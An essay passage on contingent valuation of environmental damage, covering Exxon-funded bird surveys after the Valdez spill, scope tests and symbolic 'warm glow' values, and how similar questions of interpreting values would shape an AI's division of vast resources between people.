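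Exxon quickly hired economists. William Desvousges had co-written the government's handbook on damage assessment and had just finished a report on the subject with a colleague for the American Petroleum Institute. The institute passed the report to Exxon, which hired them both within a couple of weeks. Both sides were recruiting from a small field. Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the bird survey with Desvousges, first worked for the government's lawyers, but the parties let him swap places with an economist on Exxon's side who wanted to work for the government. Desvousges also recalls discussing the issues with Kenneth Arrow, who later co-chaired the NOAA panel, and seems to count Arrow as a member of Exxon's economics team.

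The 2010 second edition of the monograph by Desvousges and colleagues contains two accounts of Exxon's part in the research. Boyle writes that the team chose its topics "without any pressure or guidance from Exxon". Desvousges writes that Exxon sent its economists a list of ideas it wanted to fund, that his team responded to several of them, and that three Exxon employees gave "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research". Exxon may have set the general subject and left the experiments to the researchers, but the two statements about guidance are hard to reconcile. Boyle also acknowledges that the team expected litigation and chose simple tests that a judge or jury could follow.

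The idea for the bird survey came from a newspaper article, which reported that more birds had died in waste-oil ponds than in the spill. Desvousges expected the survey to pass the scope test and was surprised when people gave nearly the same answer for all three quantities. If his memory is accurate, he didn't design the test to fail. The funding still matters, because a company that pays for several tests of a method it opposes needs only one of them to fail. But other researchers' surveys have failed scope tests too, so Exxon's money can't explain the whole pattern.

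A companion experiment, with 1,607 people, has attracted much less attention. It asked about a programme to reduce the harm from either small oil spills or all oil spills, and again people offered no more for the larger programme. When people were asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34 per cent agreed, but when they named their own figure, only 3 per cent offered that much. This may trouble a court more than averages that do not rise with scope, because the wording of the question directly affects the size of the damages. The researchers concluded that survey estimates of nonuse damages were "neither valid nor reliable enough" for cases in which a company has to pay.

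Alaska had commissioned its own survey, *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992), which asked a national sample of households what they would pay to prevent another spill like the Exxon Valdez. The median was roughly $31 per household, which the state multiplied by some 90 million households to estimate the damage at about $2.8 billion. No court ruled on the estimate, because Exxon settled the governments' civil claims in 1991 for $900 million. By the time the two studies appeared, the dispute had shifted to future spills. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made oil companies liable for lost nonuse values that officials could measure reliably, so their liability for these values depended on what counted as a reliable measurement.

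Carson reports that Diamond, Hausman, Kahneman, McFadden and Desvousges were among those who testified to the NOAA panel for oil and chemical companies. Diamond and Hausman (1994) then argued in *Contingent Valuation* that no survey they knew of had passed an adding-up test, and that the method was unsuitable for assessing damages or for comparing the costs and benefits of policies. Michael Hanemann defended the method in the same journal issue, in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*. He and Carson had both worked on the Alaskan study, so the main defenders were no more disinterested than the critics.

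Carson lists surveys that passed a scope test, but he also argues that motives hardly matter in economics as long as someone really would pay for a good rather than do without it. He quotes the economist Glenn Harrison, who calls his own utility "jolly" and says that what other people call theirs is their business. This argument helps a government suing an oil company. If people's answers respond to the number of birds, the government can claim the money as the value of the birds, and if they don't, it can claim the same money as the value of whatever people were paying for. Bishop (2018) finds that economists still disagree about whether values motivated by warm glow should count.

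### The bill for 100 million households

Suppose that a court takes the averages from the bird survey as the answers of 100 million households and uses them to price an oil spill. The bill depends on how the court reads the answers:

| How the court reads the answers | 2,000 birds die | 200,000 birds die |
|---|---|---|
| As they stand | $8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Proportional, priced from the answer for 2,000 | $8 billion | $800 billion |
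| Proportional, priced from the answer for 200,000 | $88 million | $8.8 billion |
| Symbolic part left out | $9 million | $930 million |
| Symbolic part counted as the payers' welfare | $7.9 billion | $8.8 billion |

The last two rows use the formula S + vN, with $78.56 for the gesture and the rest for the birds. Without the gesture, the bill could fall to zero, because the small differences between the survey's averages may be due to chance. The Congressional Research Service report *Natural Resources* describes critics' worry that nonmarket values can lead to arbitrary damages. The table is a good example, since the bill for the same 200,000 birds ranges from $930 million or less to $800 billion.

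The figures are also far above what governments claimed at the time. The Nestucca barge spill killed or injured 56,000 seabirds, and Washington State and British Columbia claimed more than $10 million. At $10 million, that is about $180 a bird. The figure from the table is $4,650 a bird, even without the symbolic part. Almost anything valued this way would get a high figure, because small sums are added up across 100 million households.

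A company responsible for one very large spill has no reason to want the linear repair. For 250,000 birds, the bill is $1 trillion using the per-bird value from the smallest programme and $11 billion using the value from the largest, compared with about $9 billion from the unrepaired answers. Exxon benefited instead from the conclusion that the answers measured nothing a court should use. The symbolic reading can also help a polluter if the court leaves out the symbolic part.

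A good argument for leaving S out of damages is that damages should compensate for what an oil spill destroyed. If S is what the act of paying is worth to the shopper, the spill doesn't destroy it, because she can still make her gesture for other birds or another cause. Carson adds that Andreoni's model of warm glow doesn't cover people who pay anonymous taxes, which is perhaps the most common way surveys ask for money.

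The argument is weaker if her $80 reflects distress at the deaths, since the spill does cause that distress. It fails completely if she pictured a single bird and named a sum to match her feeling. In that case the $80 expresses concern for the birds, even though she didn't account for how many died, and a court would be wrong to exclude it as symbolic. Because a court might exclude symbolic answers, polluters have a reason to describe any answer that doesn't vary with the number of birds as symbolic, whether or not it is.

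Flat damages also create odd incentives. The first 2,000 bird deaths cost the company $4 million each, but the next 198,000 cost it only about $4,000 each. The company therefore has a very strong reason to prevent spills but much less reason to contain one that has started. If each spill is billed separately, a hundred small accidents that kill 2,000 birds each would cost $800 billion, while one disaster that kills the same total would cost $8.8 billion.

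The appeals court's preference for restoration over compensation avoids some of these problems. The cost of restoring a colony depends on how many birds it has lost, and can be estimated without surveying shoppers. But it leaves out whatever people lose before the birds recover, and any loss that can't be repaired.

### Which animals and causes gain

Linear values often favour numerous animals and symbolic values often favour striking ones, but the linear result depends on which of a person's answers sets the price per animal. Suppose a shopper offers $40 for any programme that saves dolphins and $10 for any programme that saves a certain small fish, and the existing programmes save 100 dolphins and a million fish. If her offers are prices for one animal, the dolphin programme is worth $4,000 to her and the fish programme $10 million. If they are prices for the existing programmes, the dolphin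 programme is worth $40 and the fish programme $10. Both calculations are compatible with value rising in proportion to the number of animals saved, but the second still ranks the dolphin programme higher.

The linear repair reliably favours larger numbers only among animals of the same kind. Between kinds, the result also depends on how much weight an individual of each kind gets. Effective altruists often cite a figure of about 440 billion shrimp farmed a year, while malaria kills about half a million people. Anyone who thinks a person's death matters more than 880,000 times as much as a shrimp's suffering will still put malaria first, without giving up linearity. Insects and other small wild animals are more numerous still, so the weight given to each one matters even more.

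The argument from each bird doesn't simply carry over to future people, who could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. A bird in an oil pond suffers if nobody helps it, but a person who never exists isn't there to lose anything. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, acknowledges that people today don't find it at all intuitive that a society would be better just for having more people. Someone can therefore value rescues in proportion to the number rescued without valuing new lives in the same way. But linear values clearly favour future people who will exist anyway and whom we could protect from harm.

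Large programmes gain less from the linear repair than one might expect, because a donor with linear values will still choose a small charity over a large one if it saves more birds per dollar. The repair only removes the advantage a small programme has when people offer $80 whatever its size.

On the symbolic reading, a cause gains when people can easily see it as standing for something they care about. Visitors to the Exploratorium offered more for turtles than for reptiles, and a Wisconsin landowner felt most responsible for the lakes beside his own property. The shopper gains too, since her money goes to causes that express her commitments. The amount these causes receive depends on cues about how large a decent gesture is, not on the number of animals saved, so a charity that mentions $400 can expect much larger offers than one that mentions $5.

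Less attractive species can still benefit when they share a habitat with a popular one. Carson describes a survey about buying land that shelters five endangered species. One group of people learns that the purchase will protect all five, and another learns that it will protect two. People in the second group may sensibly assume that it will protect the other three as well. Donations to protect an eagle may likewise save the beetles in its forest. This doesn't help farmed animals or animals that share no habitat with a popular species.

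In a contingent valuation survey, an animal's value also depends on how many people are paying. At 4 cents per household, a bird is worth $4 million in a country of 100 million households and $80,000 in a country of 2 million. Scaling the answers linearly with the number of birds makes the birds within one survey count equally, but a bird in a large, wealthy country still counts for more than the same bird elsewhere. Someone who objects to flat answers because each bird matters equally should find this just as objectionable.

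### Dividing much larger resources

An AI system with vast resources to divide might be able to satisfy two groups of people with different values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes such a bargain. Most people might be content with a happy, familiar kind of society, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible in the universe. The majority could then take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Forethought counts about 20 billion of those, so the minority would lose almost nothing by giving up the Milky Way. Each group would regard the result as nearly the best possible.

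A smaller example shows why this can work. Suppose that there are 100 units of resources, and that the shopper's values are satiable, meaning that a modest amount satisfies them almost completely. With r units, her values are satisfied to the degree

r ÷ (r + 0.01)

so a single unit brings her to 99 per cent. Her neighbour's values are linear, and each unit adds one percentage point. If the two would otherwise fight over everything, with an even chance of either taking it all, each can expect 50 per cent. An AI that gives her one unit and him 99 brings both of them to 99 per cent.

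The bargain changes if each of them already owns 50 units. She is then at 99.98 per cent, and giving up 49 units would lower that by only about one percentage point, but she has no reason to do so unless he offers something in return. Having values that are easy to satisfy doesn't entitle anyone else to the remainder. Forethought lists several differences that could make a trade possible. Some people may care especially about resources in our own solar system while others don't mind where theirs are, and some may want resources sooner than others or be less willing to take risks.

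Symbolic values are not always satiable. Forethought mentions people who might want ever more shrines to themselves, or more galaxy-scale art installations than their rivals. Some commitments are also prohibitions. Someone content with one protected forest takes very little from others, but someone who thinks nobody should use animals as raw material would object to that use in every galaxy.

People who think value has an upper limit may still want a lot of resources. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can change the total only slightly, so the view is almost linear in practice, just as diminishing value was for the birds. People who hold it will compete for resources as people with a linear view do. The bargain takes few resources only with people whose limit applies to the difference humanity makes, and only if that limit is fairly low.

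Two groups with linear values usually have much less to offer each other. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who want to worship different gods and would each do better to trade with an environmentalist. This problem may get worse as people grow richer. Someone who already has all the comforts she wants will spend her next million on whichever desire is hardest to exhaust, which could as easily be living for thousands of years as helping others. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists will make up only about one in a hundred of those whose values are roughly linear. The little evidence we have is discouraging, since billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

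A group could also demand resources by threatening to create things that another group hates. *Better Futures*, the Forethought series to which these essays belong, calculates in footnotes how much damage this might do. If people use one per cent of all resources to carry out threats, and bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses two percentage points of its value. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the future's total value is negative. The bargain can also fail because only a few people have the power to take part, or because a majority bans something that only a minority values much.

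Birds can't bargain, so they depend on the people who speak for them. Forethought hopes that a minority who cared about digital beings could trade with a majority who didn't for better treatment of them, if that took few enough resources. The same might work for wild animals, but much would depend on how the AI interprets the shopper's concern for birds. If her concern is a gesture, one unit satisfies it and the neighbour spends the rest on something else. If it is linear, she will want to spend all 50 of her units on birds. The shopper does well under the gesture reading if it is correct, but the birds do badly under it either way.

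### Choosing the procedure

Whoever chooses the idealization procedure can therefore move nearly half of the resources in this example without taking sides between the shopper and her neighbour. A rule of least change keeps her flat answers and gives her one unit, while a procedure that strengthens her sympathy for each bird gives her a claim to 50. If her values are linear and the AI treats them as satiable, she loses 98 per cent of what she could have achieved. If her values are satiable and the AI treats them as linear, she gains less than one percentage point, but the neighbour drops from 99 per cent to 50.

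These consequences give people a reason to influence the procedure. An advocate for the birds will want the AI to treat her concern as linear, and the neighbour will want the AI to treat it as a gesture, just as Alaska and Exxon preferred different accounts of what survey answers meant. Forethought lists some of the settings that any such procedure needs, such as how to resolve conflicts among a person's preferences, how to weigh first intuitions against simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far reflection may move someone from her initial views. A designer could get the result he wanted by adjusting any of these, without lying about her, and each adjustment would look like a technical detail.

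The timing of an agreement also matters. Many people might now settle for a guarantee of comfort and security and leave everything else to others. Once they have that comfort, they may want a large share of what remains, and the same bargaining rule will give a very different result. An early agreement would require people with linear values to concede little, but it would bind the others before they knew what they were giving up.

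Forethought also sees an advantage in deciding early. People don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they may be more willing to accept a fair procedure now than once they know what it would conclude about them. The economists who argued over the bird survey already knew which answer their clients needed. People choosing an idealization procedure would know less, but they could still make some guesses. An effective altruist probably expects reflection to make others care more about numbers, while a charity that raises money with photographs of pandas has reason to hope it won't.
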